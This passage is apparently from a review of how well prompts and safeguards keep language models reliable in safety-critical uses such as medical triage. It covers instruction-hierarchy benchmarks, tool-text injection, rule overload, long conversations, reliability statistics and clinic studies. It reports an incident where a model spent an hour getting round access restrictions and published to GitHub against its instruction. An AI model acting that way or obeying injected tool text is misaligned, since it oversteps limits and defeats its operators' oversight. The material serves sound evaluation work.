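The procedure begins with four sets of instructions, including a document of about 4,000 words on the user's background, the errors to watch for and how the user and the model should work together. Jadad reports that these instructions produced the behaviour he wanted at first, but that the behaviour did not last under pressure. He then added a seven-stage sequence that repeats the long document, shows the model examples of good and bad collaboration, gives it accounts from earlier sessions, and tests it with missing information, time pressure and direct challenges. If the model slips back into flattery, vague answers or automatic agreement and does not recover after three warnings,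 the session ends.

He tried this with seven models between August and October 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The three business vignettes were about a company with a single founder, housing for older people and an investment fund to reduce loneliness. Five models adopted the desired behaviour after the initial stages, while GPT-4o and Llama took longer and seemed less stable. The behaviour deteriorated in long sessions with every model, and several short sessions worked better than one long one.

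These are one person's qualitative judgments. Jadad wrote the instructions, acted as the only human partner and assessed the results, and he gives no counts of each model's slips. He also continued the sessions until he and the model could keep up the desired behaviour through to a final decision, so reaching that point was partly a stopping condition rather than an independent result. The study measured how the models behaved in conversation, not whether the decisions were good, and the vignettes had no known right answers.

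Jadad's finding that a detailed prompt was not enough is a reasonable warning, but the study cannot show that the longer sequence fixed the problem. He presents the work as a source of hypotheses and lists nine. Two of them concern the most important missing comparisons, which are whether people decide differently with the procedure than with the same model used normally, and whether fewer than five layers would work as well. A fair test would also need a group that spends the same time on the decision without a model, because some sessions lasted up to six hours and careful thought alone might help. The results should be judged by people who don't know which procedure produced each decision.

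### The "R0" system prompt

The "R0" proposal puts its steps into one system prompt, mainly for software development. The prompt instructs the model to pause, discard its first impulse, and then check whether the plan fits the request, what it could break, whether it includes changes nobody asked for, and whether a smaller change would do. Its developer describes a model that was asked to alter a single setting and responded with a 47-line change that broke the code.

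R0 acts before the model writes its first token, as does any system prompt. The developer argues that other methods act after the model has started writing. Before the first token, the model has no finished answer to discard, and the R0 instructions change the probabilities of the next token in the same way as any other text. A model can do more work before its visible answer by writing out its reasoning, but it also produces that reasoning token by token.

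The evidence consists of informal observations from more than 500 sessions and a program that the developer built with the prompt in one session. The program passed all 124 of its tests, which is evidence that it worked but not that R0 was the reason. The developer also argues that similar effects on models from different companies make a placebo explanation unlikely, but a simple reminder to be careful could also affect all of those models.

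To test R0, a developer could give one model the same coding requests under four conditions: no system prompt, unrelated text as long as the R0 prompt, the R0 prompt itself, and the single sentence "Change only what the user asked for". The developer would mainly measure whether the code works and how many unrequested changes it contains. If the single sentence did as well as the full prompt, the pause and the four checks would be unnecessary.

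## Whether guidance holds when conditions change

The experiments described so far mostly tested guidance under fixed conditions. In a live triage service, patients ask for things the system prompt rules out, the operator keeps adding rules, conversations grow longer, and the provider replaces the model. Guidance that worked when first tested can fail after any of these changes.

### Conflicting instructions

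Suppose the system prompt has a rule against recommending doses of prescription drugs, and a patient asks what dose to take. The model receives both texts as a single sequence of tokens, with markers showing where the system prompt ends and the patient's message begins. Whether the model gives the system prompt priority depends on its training, because nothing in the calculation forces it to.

Developers want models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt ranks above the user's messages, and those rank above text that tools return, such as web pages. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues formalized this ranking in 2024 and proposed training models to respect it. Developers generally do this by giving the model examples of conflicting instructions and adjusting its weights towards replies that follow the higher-ranking one.

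*IH-Benchmark*, from the AI security company HiddenLayer, measured adherence at both levels of this hierarchy. It tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, running each five times. The table shows four of the configurations, whose models are no longer the newest.

| Model | Kept the system prompt's rule against the user | Kept to the user's task against text from a tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
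| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

When the instructions did not conflict, the models passed 96.6% of the control tests for system prompts and 98.3% of those for tools, so most failures came from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task. Grok's results show that a model can resist users well and still follow instructions it finds in a document.

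Adherence also depends on the kind of rule. When the system prompt and the user conflicted, models followed restrictions on topic and opinion 93.8% of the time, but reported the details the system prompt required only 68.7% of the time. Operators should therefore separately test the rules that matter most for safety.

In the benchmark described earlier, the strictest version of each rule also required a scripted refusal, so a reply that kept the rule but refused in other words counted as a failure. The drop from 93.2% to 85.0% with firmer wording therefore does not show that models broke the original rules more often.

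*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that some models do not follow the hierarchy. Of eight models, some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and the rest were unaffected by which of the two contained the instruction. Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight. The conflicts concerned format, wording and style, so the pattern may differ for medical rules.

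In Chun and Elkins's loan, grade-appeal and triage cases, emotional stories hardly affected the models' decisions, but a one-line instruction that contradicted the decision rules shifted decisions by 51 percentage points. Seven of the eight models followed the instruction. The eight were GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3 and four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

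With that instruction in place, the emotional and neutral versions of a case still differed by only 0.3 points, because the decisions for both had changed together. A test that compared only those two versions would have missed the failure. Following such an instruction is an error if it came from an applicant, but a lender may change its own rules.

Measurements of adherence can be wrong. A program can check for a forbidden word, but researchers often use a language model to judge rules about meaning. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that these judges tended to prefer replies that followed the user and broke the system prompt. On one group of examples with frequent conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A detailed marking scheme may prevent this. The judge in *IH-Benchmark* had one and agreed with human labels on all 300 replies checked.

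### Many instructions at once

An operator who discovers an error often adds a rule to prevent it, and over time the prompt fills with rules. Researchers measure adherence to many rules in two ways. Per-instruction accuracy is the share of individual rules that the model follows, and all-instruction accuracy is the share of replies that follow every rule. If a model follows each of *n* rules with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, then

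*all-instruction accuracy = pⁿ*.

| Chance of following each rule | All of 10 rules | All of 40 rules | All of 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 45% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 2% |

Models can do worse than the formula predicts because rules interfere with one another. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5, followed a limit on characters per line 99% and 97% of the time when it was the only instruction. When the prompt contained five other instructions, they followed it 20% and 2% of the time.

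Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models) between 10 and 160 rules at once. The rules set word counts, required and forbidden words, opening and closing text, and the number of paragraphs, so a program could check them. By 80 rules, no model produced a single reply that followed them all. Even a model that followed 95% of the rules on average would almost never produce a perfect reply, so the result may be less bad than it sounds. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

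In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) designed a test that separates the number of rules from their difficulty. Each rule tells the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, and a program checks every replacement. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct. When every word in the text needed replacing, its capacity fell to 18 or 19. A 95% success rate would be far too low for a rule about emergencies, so a triage service would need to give this model fewer rules to use it safely.

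Most triage rules concern particular symptoms, so a single reply needs to follow only a few of them. Eighty such rules might therefore cause fewer failures than 80 rules about format. But the model has to recognise which rules apply. Kutomanov reviews AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark built from the long instructions of real applications, including conditional ones. The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the benchmark's instructions.

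Extra rules can also make a model's work worse. In another experiment that Kutomanov reviews, requiring a particular answer format reduced one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93% to 27%. An operator who adds a rule should check the quality of the model's advice as well as whether the model follows the rule.

Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often restored adherence to 90–100% in the same experiment. Moving them elsewhere has less predictable effects. Eliav compared putting 160 rules in the system prompt with putting them in the user's message. The choice helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth.

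### Long conversations

In a long conversation, the system prompt stays at the beginning while messages accumulate after it. The model generates each reply from the whole text, so the guidance becomes a smaller part of its input. That input also includes the model's earlier replies, and a reply that breaks a rule may make later violations more likely.

To test whether guidance holds throughout a conversation, researchers check the same rule after every turn (one message and its reply). The longest test that Kutomanov reviews is SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark with conversations of 50 turns. Its requirements cover style, language, format and numerical limits, and are taken from real conversations. Adherence to a single requirement fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. It fell by more than 38% with several requirements at once, and by more than 40% when the user introduced them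 one after another. Replacing a requirement midway restored adherence to its original level, but adherence then declined faster. A language model judged the replies, so these figures are less certain than those from tests that a program can score.

Models fail partly because they miss requirements given earlier in the conversation. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 test with conversations about images, users added requirements over as many as 20 turns. On average, three models followed 81% of the requirements at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised adherence by an average of 22.3 percentage points. A triage service could repeat its emergency rule before every reply, but the operator would need to test whether this works for that rule.

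A single-message test would miss these failures. A patient might ask about a sore throat and not mention until 30 messages later that they can no longer swallow. To test the emergency rule, the operator should put the same warning sign early in some conversations and late in others, then compare how often the chatbot recommends emergency care.

### When the model can act

Instructions also have to hold when a model works alone for hours. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that the company had told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model, and the benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way past restrictions on outside access, then followed the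 benchmark's instructions and published its work on GitHub.

As in the tool conflicts in *IH-Benchmark*, the model in this case found text during its task that contradicted its user's request. Earlier models did not publish their results, but OpenAI says this was because they gave up when they could not get past the restrictions. They therefore appeared to follow the instruction partly because their ability was limited, and a more capable model could break it. This single incident does not show how often such failures happen.

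If an adviser breaks an instruction, a person can still question or ignore its bad advice, but an agent that does so may have caused harm before anyone sees its output. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The company also found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, and that retraining them on this skill helped.

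### A new model or new documents

Guidance works by shifting the probabilities a model has learned, so the same words can have a different effect on another model. In *IH-Benchmark*, Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite passed 31.0% and 31.6% of the tests without a warning about untrusted text from tools. With a detailed warning in the system prompt, Grok passed 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%. An operator who developed the warning on Grok and then switched to Nova would lose almost all of its benefit.

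Supporting documents can change a model's advice even when the model and its instructions stay the same. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this by running 34 models from seven families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, MedGemma, DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-OSS) on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions.

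A radiologist labelled every wrong option that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement, and choosing one counted as a high-risk error. Dangerous overconfidence meant making a high-risk error and giving much the same answer on repeated runs. The table shows averages over the 34 models, as percentages of all questions.

| What the model received | Correct answers | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
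|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A radiologist's note supporting the correct answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same note with one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from a single search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a search and analysis in several steps | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as the model could take in | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

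Compared with the simpler search method, the more elaborate one raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, but it also raised high-risk errors by 0.7 points and dangerous overconfidence by 2.3 points. An operator who tracked only accuracy would have recorded an improvement and missed both of these increases.

The increase in high-risk errors is between one and two questions per model, which is too small to be sure of with 200 questions. The increase in dangerous overconfidence is larger, at almost five questions. The radiologist's notes greatly improved both accuracy and safety, but the radiologist wrote them knowing the right answers, so those results show an upper limit and not what a real service could achieve.

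The absolute error rates also depend on the labels. A second radiologist independently labelled all the options and in only 59.8% of cases agreed with the first about which were high-risk.

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on the conditions of use than on the model. Conditions explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while model family explained 8%. But two of the six conditions nearly gave the models the answer, which increases the share due to conditions. About 43% of the variation was not explained by conditions, family or their combination, and some of it reflects differences between large and small models in the same family. So although the results show that documents matter a great deal, they don't show that the choice of model matters little.

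Running the models repeatedly did not reliably reveal their dangerous answers. When the models received only the question, their consistency across runs averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors, where 100% means the same answer every time. In a separate test with eight models, taking a majority vote over up to 20 runs changed average accuracy and high-risk error rates by less than one percentage point.

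The format and length of the documents can also affect reliability. Eliav presented the same invented facts as a table, as prose, as plain lines, and as text with headings and bullet points. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by as much as 48 percentage points between formats. Near their maximum input length, models refused to answer more often, at rates reaching 79–90%. In triage, adding documents could therefore leave a patient without advice.

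### When to test again

Wind and colleagues recommend that a clinical team repeat the safety measurements on its own cases before counting a model upgrade as a safety improvement. The same reasoning applies to any change in what the model receives or how the service uses its reply. For example, the team would need to test again if a new form changed how patients describe their symptoms, but not if only the colour scheme changed.

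The operator first needs a stored set of cases with agreed answers. The set should include ordinary messages, equivalent rewordings, positive controls, conflicts between instructions, complete long conversations and every serious failure from past use. The hardest cases deserve special attention. When Wind and colleagues gave 34 models only the question, more than half of the models made high-risk errors on 15 of the 200 questions, and all 34 got two of those 15 wrong. The table is a proposal based on the failures described above.

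| Change | Stored cases to rerun |
|---|---|
| New model, model version, temperature or reasoning setting | All |
| New, edited or moved instruction | Every case the instruction applies to, every emergency and conflict case, and a sample of the rest |
| New documents, search method or document format | Cases that use the documents, cases where a document contradicts the guidance, and the hardest cases |
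| Longer conversations | Complete conversations, with the warning sign at different points |
| New group of patients or type of question | All emergency cases, plus new cases for that group or question |
| New tool or permission to act | All, in a simulated setting where actions have no real effects |
| No known change | A small fixed selection, on a regular schedule |

The last row is necessary because a provider can update a hosted model without the operator noticing. Adding an instruction requires a broad retest because the new instruction can weaken the existing ones.

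The operator should run the old and new versions of the model on the same cases in mixed order and check whether missed emergencies, needless referrals and abstentions stay within limits set in advance. If the provider has already withdrawn the old model, the operator can only compare the new results with stored ones, so it is worth saving the complete replies from each test.

A single pass is weak evidence that a past failure is gone. OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying situations in which its model had misbehaved, and noted that the model would not necessarily repeat the same behaviour each time. If a version of the service misses an emergency in a fraction *r* of runs, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent runs is

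*(1 − r)ⁿ*.

The operator needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss if the true miss rate is 5%, and 299 runs if it is 1%. Those results apply only to the emergency tested, so the operator also needs to test many different emergencies.

When the operator edits the guidance to fix failures on stored cases, those cases become development cases, so the set needs a supply of new cases. OpenAI built new tests from failures that its earlier tests had missed, and a triage operator could do the same with reported errors.

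## What safety-critical use requires beyond a prompt

An operator who calls a triage chatbot safe is making a claim about rare events, for example that the chatbot misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergencies. Guidance that did well on a few hundred test cases may meet that limit, but the test is too small to show that it does.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

The chance of no misses in *n* independent trials, (1 − *r*)ⁿ, also limits what a clean test can show. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate *r* at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound after *n* trials without a miss is approximately

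*3 ÷ n*.

| Emergencies tested without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the operator would need about 47,000 trials. A chatbot that meets the requirement can also fail the test by chance. If it misses 1 in 20,000 emergencies, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a miss.

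The trials must also represent real use. Running 300 scenarios 100 times each produces 30,000 replies, but repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent evidence. The operator still could not rule out that the chatbot always misses a kind of emergency that makes up 1% of real ones. If one patient in ten has an emergency, finding 30,000 emergencies takes about 300,000 patients. A grader that catches 77% of harmful replies, as Kaplan's did, raises the number of clean trials needed from 30,000 to about 39,000.

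Published tests are far smaller. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, asked medical professionals to rate 59 answers and found no serious safety problem, but the 95% interval for the rate of such problems still reached 6.1%. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues' main set of triage cases contained 64 emergencies, so even a perfect score would have left an upper bound of nearly 5% on the failure rate.

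### Repeated runs of risky prompts

Engineers sometimes test electronics under heat and vibration to bring out faults sooner. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies the same idea to language models by running each prompt many times. Broadwater gave 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, to GPT-4o and three smaller open models. For comparison with ordinary benchmarks, each model answered each prompt three times at temperature 0. In the stress test, each model answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o-mini labelled the replies.

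Running the same prompt many times can reveal failures that happen only occasionally. A prompt that causes a failure in 5% of runs has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row, but only a 0.6% chance of passing 100. An operator could use this method to find emergency messages that the chatbot usually handles correctly but sometimes misses.

Broadwater also claims that shallow testing hid large differences between models. In the three-run test, Google's Gemma 3N scored 0.978 out of 1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. In the 100-run test, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Extra runs alone cannot explain the different results, because three runs give the same failure rate as 100 on average, only less precisely. Under the published scoring rules, the 100-run results correspond to scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. These are too far below the three-run scores to be chance,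 so the two tests probably scored the replies differently. The study is therefore better evidence for repeating individual prompts than for the claim that shallow testing hides differences between models.

Lowering the temperature did not reliably prevent failures. In a preliminary test, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main test, GPT-OSS's rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Most of the prompts were requests a model should refuse, such as help with fraud, so these rates do not apply to triage.

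### Why severity matters as well as frequency

The size of the difference between Gemma and GPT-OSS depends on what counts as a failure.

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content, or no clear refusal of a harmful request | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Any of the above, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, which a user would notice and ignore. A fluent reply that tells a patient with an emergency to stay home is much more dangerous, partly because the patient cannot see that it is wrong.

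Combining all failures into one rate can hide a rise in the most serious ones. Suppose an update cuts garbled replies from 100 to 50 per 10,000 conversations but increases missed emergencies from 1 to 5. The total falls from 101 to 55, even though the service has become more dangerous. The operator should therefore set a separate limit for each level of severity and test most extensively for the most serious failures.

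Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. An operator who has tested a model on 30,000 emergencies may therefore have to repeat much of the testing after a model update. This is a practical reason to put the most important protections in software that does not change with the model.

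### Fixed routing and coded rules

Fixed routing answers recognised emergencies with a reply that experts wrote in advance, so the model does not compose the advice. Jha and colleagues built this into a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and newborns in India. The software looks for the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age, then for warning signs. It uses fixed patterns to find explicit statements, such as "severe bleeding", and compares meanings to recognise vaguer descriptions. A severe headache with changes in vision counts as a crisis during pregnancy, but as a same-day problem after the birth. If the software finds no warning sign, GPT-4-Turbo answers using a collection of medical guidelines and can still refer the user to emergency care.

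On 150 test questions, the system escalated 78 of 90 urgent cases and wrongly escalated 9 of the 60 others. The 78 included 43 of the 45 cases that needed emergency care immediately and 35 of the 45 that needed care the same day. These figures include escalations by the language model, so they do not show how well the fixed routing works alone.

The researchers also tested the system on 781 real questions. A language model rated its handling of emergencies at 1.12 with routing and 1.22 without, on a scale from 1 (best) to 3. Only 17 questions triggered a fixed reply. Experts approved all four emergency replies, but one possible crisis, a vague description of pain, had received a refusal intended for off-topic questions. The experts checked only the fixed replies, so their review does not show how many emergencies the system missed among the other 764 questions. The fixed replies were only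 in English, although many users wrote in Hindi or Assamese.

Code can also check a recommendation after the model has written it. If a patient's record shows blood oxygen below 92%, a program can replace any advice to stay at home. This works only if the record contains the measurement. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, used decision trees in its record system before it adopted language models. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), such rule-based systems struggled with the variety of cases clinicians saw each day. Coded rules are therefore better at preventing a short list of dangerous errors than at giving general advice.

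### A statistical cap on missed findings

Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance*, tried to limit missed findings in chest X-rays. Their system, ConfGuide, starts with a classifier that scores 14 possible labels for each image, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. The software flags every label whose score is above a cut-off. It lowers the cut-off until, on *n* images with known answers,

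*(sum of the images' miss rates + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ cap*.

An image's miss rate is the share of its true labels that the software did not flag. The average miss rate on new images of the same kind should then be no higher than the cap.

MedGemma 27B, a medical model, writes arguments for and against each flagged label, and a doctor makes the final decision. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B were used in place of the doctor.

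Banerjee and colleagues set the cap at 45%, and the software missed 43% of findings on 500 test images. The cap worked as intended, but a service that missed so many findings would not be safe. A cap of 10% reduced the miss rate to about 9%, but the software then flagged an average of 11.6 of the 14 labels, which would give a doctor little help in narrowing the possibilities. The researchers' reason for choosing 45% was statistical rather than clinical, since small changes to the cap near that value did not affect the results.

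The cap also applies only to the flags, not to the final decisions. The simulated doctors could reject flags but not add any, so they could only increase the number of missed findings. The software flagged eight of the nine collapsed lungs, and both simulated doctors rejected all eight after reading the arguments. Without the arguments, Qwen had kept two of them. Nine cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a guarantee at one step may not hold after the next. Over all 14 labels, the share of accepted flags that were correct rose from 25% for the software alone to 44% when GPT-4o-mini made the decisions, so an operator who looked only at that figure would have seen an improvement.

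A very low cap also needs a lot of data. Even if the software misses nothing on the *n* images with known answers, the formula cannot support a cap below 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). A cap of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 such images. The guarantee holds only on average, so the software can still perform badly on a rare condition.

### A proposal for layered contracts

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing safety checks for AI agents into three layers. It gives illustrative figures but no experimental results.

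In the paper's example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. Before the robot moves, the user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and rules such as those about rest periods. The operational layer uses sensors to determine whether the robot may act in the current conditions, and blocks entry to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer monitors the robot's movements and limits its force. Each layer has a contract stating what it assumes and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold, and its guarantees provide the next layer's assumptions.

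If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, then

*chance that all three hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2*.

If the probability for each layer is 99.9%, the whole system is safe at least 99.7% of the time, whether or not the layers fail independently. However, someone has to estimate each probability, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that there are no usable methods yet for doing this with language-model agents.

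The paper's best argument is that an instruction written before the robot moves cannot establish that a room is free when the robot arrives, so some check has to happen later. Its claim that exactly three layers are necessary is weaker. The paper allows that one component could do all the checks at different times, but counts this as rebuilding the three layers inside that component. The claim also fits poorly with an assistant that only gives written advice, because it has no movements to control.

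### When two safeguards fail together

The robot is safe only if every layer works. A task on which several layers fail counts as one unsafe task, so overlapping failures reduce the total number of unsafe tasks. But overlap makes a backup less useful, because a backup helps only when it works in the cases where the main system has failed.

Suppose a triage chatbot misses about 5% of emergencies, and the operator adds a second model that also misses about 5%. If their failures were independent, they would both miss the same emergency only about 0.25% of the time. But some patients describe emergencies vaguely, and those cases are hard for both models. Suppose each model misses 80% of the vague cases and 1% of the clear ones, and their errors are independent within each group.

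| Description | Emergencies | Missed by the chatbot | Missed by the second model | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,500 | 95 | 95 | 1 |
| Vague | 500 | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| Total | 10,000 | 495 | 495 | 321 |

Together they miss 321 emergencies, about 13 times as many as multiplying the two rates predicts. The correct calculation is

*chance that both miss = chance that the chatbot misses × chance that the second model misses, given that the chatbot has missed*.

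The last probability is 321 ÷ 495, or 65%, not 5%. An operator should therefore test the second model on emergencies the chatbot missed, as well as on a general sample.

Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Using models from different companies may help, but Bensalem and colleagues point out that leading models share much of their training data. Giving the second safeguard new information would probably help more. If it asked every patient directly about breathing, chest pain and fainting, and so missed only 20% of the vague cases, the two safeguards together would miss about 81 emergencies instead of 321.

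### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

Many services rely on a person as the second safeguard. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined how this worked in 16 Penda Health clinics between July and September 2024. Most of the staff were clinical officers, non-physicians who can diagnose and prescribe independently. They could press a button in the patient's record to send the notes, without identifying details, to GPT-4o with one of four system prompts. The officer then decided what to do with the advice.

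Staff used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 records in which staff had chosen the most detailed prompt, comparing the notes before and after the advice.

| Reviewers' finding | Records |
|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's initial notes | 547 (37%) |
| Advice fully or mostly followed local guidelines | 1,455 (99%) |
| Advice led to the full or partial removal of a risk in the initial notes | 118 (8.0%) |
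| Advice contained a harmful recommendation | 115 (7.8%) |
| Harmful recommendation appeared at least partly in the final notes | 67 (4.6%) |

The most common problem in the harmful recommendations was an unsuitable medicine, followed by failure to mention an important possible diagnosis. Reviewers considered 37 of the 115 harmful recommendations a major concern. Follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the advice.

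The tool reduced a risk in more records than it added one, but these counts do not show whether it was beneficial overall, because they do not weight cases by severity. The study also had no comparison group, and some clinicians might have corrected their notes or chosen the harmful treatment even without the tool.

A later trial in the same clinics provides stronger evidence about patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a version of the tool that gave advice automatically. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.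 The trial therefore did not establish a benefit to patients, although the AI group wrote better notes and treatment plans.

Independent reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to the AI. With 4,693 patients in the AI group, the 3 ÷ *n* rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,560 on the rate of such events, assuming that reviewers would have recognised every one. The researchers state that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms, and that measuring modest differences in rare outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

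### The critique of July 2026

In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) use the study of clinic records to argue that language models are not yet safe for triage with little or no clinician involvement. They emphasise that 7.8% of the records contained harmful advice and that clinicians adopted more than half of it, at least in part. In their view, the tool's high average performance hid these dangerous cases.

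Sivanathan and colleagues give an incomplete account of the study. They call it prospective, although the researchers reviewed past records. They leave out the 118 records in which the tool reduced a risk, and they do not discuss the randomized trial, which had appeared the month before. The study also tested a tool for clinicians, which Sivanathan and colleagues say is not the use that concerns them.

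The clinic results still partly support their conclusion. Clinicians did not act on 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations, and a patient using a chatbot alone would not have had that protection. The critique also cites a randomized study of 1,298 members of the public. Three older models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given complete descriptions, but in fewer than 34.5% when people described the problem in conversation. The people who used the models did no better than a control group. In another study it cites, models flagged insufficient information in 5.2% of replies when given a complete history, and in only 13.8% when given 20% of one.

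Sivanathan and colleagues want tests to withhold important facts, penalise missed emergencies more than needless referrals, and confirm that results with simulated patients predict results with real ones. These requirements are sensible for patient-facing triage. The paper's evidence is much weaker against tools that support clinicians, because the trial found no sign of harm from such a tool.

### Why human review is not an independent check

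Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice that one would have rejected without the system. If clinicians in the study of records had let through only 5% of harmful recommendations, those recommendations would have reached about 0.4% of final notes, but they reached 4.6%. Some of this may not have been over-reliance, because some clinicians may have planned the same treatment before reading the advice.

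A reviewer's errors can overlap with the model's for several reasons. Both may be working from the same notes and miss a symptom the notes omit. The reviewer may also read the recommendation before forming an opinion, which makes it harder to think of alternatives. When most advice is good, checking it can seem unnecessary. Time is also short, with a median consultation of 11 minutes in the trial.

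People can also trust a system too little. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice linked to the most serious alerts and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe. Clinicians followed only 195 of the 1,000 in full. The experts judged the clinicians' decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases, at least 634 of which involved advice rated safe. Clinicians therefore probably ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice.

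ConfGuide's arguments for and against each finding are meant to make clinicians think critically about the flags. Only two clinicians have tried the system, making 15 decisions each, so it is not yet clear whether the arguments have this effect. A more direct approach is to have clinicians record a judgment before seeing the model's advice, preferably after examining the patient or asking questions that the notes do not answer. This takes more time, so an operator might reserve it for decisions where an error could be fatal.

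The operator can measure how much protection review provides by planting wrong recommendations in simulated cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. Even if reviewers caught all 100 planted errors, they could still miss up to about 3% of similar errors.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their use, and providers must declare their accuracy in the instructions. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against measures and probability thresholds chosen beforehand, but the Act does not set a maximum failure rate. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

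These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

In the United States, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026.

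Software that advises patients does not qualify for this exclusion. The FDA can therefore regulate a triage chatbot as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. A tool for clinicians can qualify if they can review the basis for its advice, but in the Kenyan records, clinicians who were free to reject harmful advice often did not.
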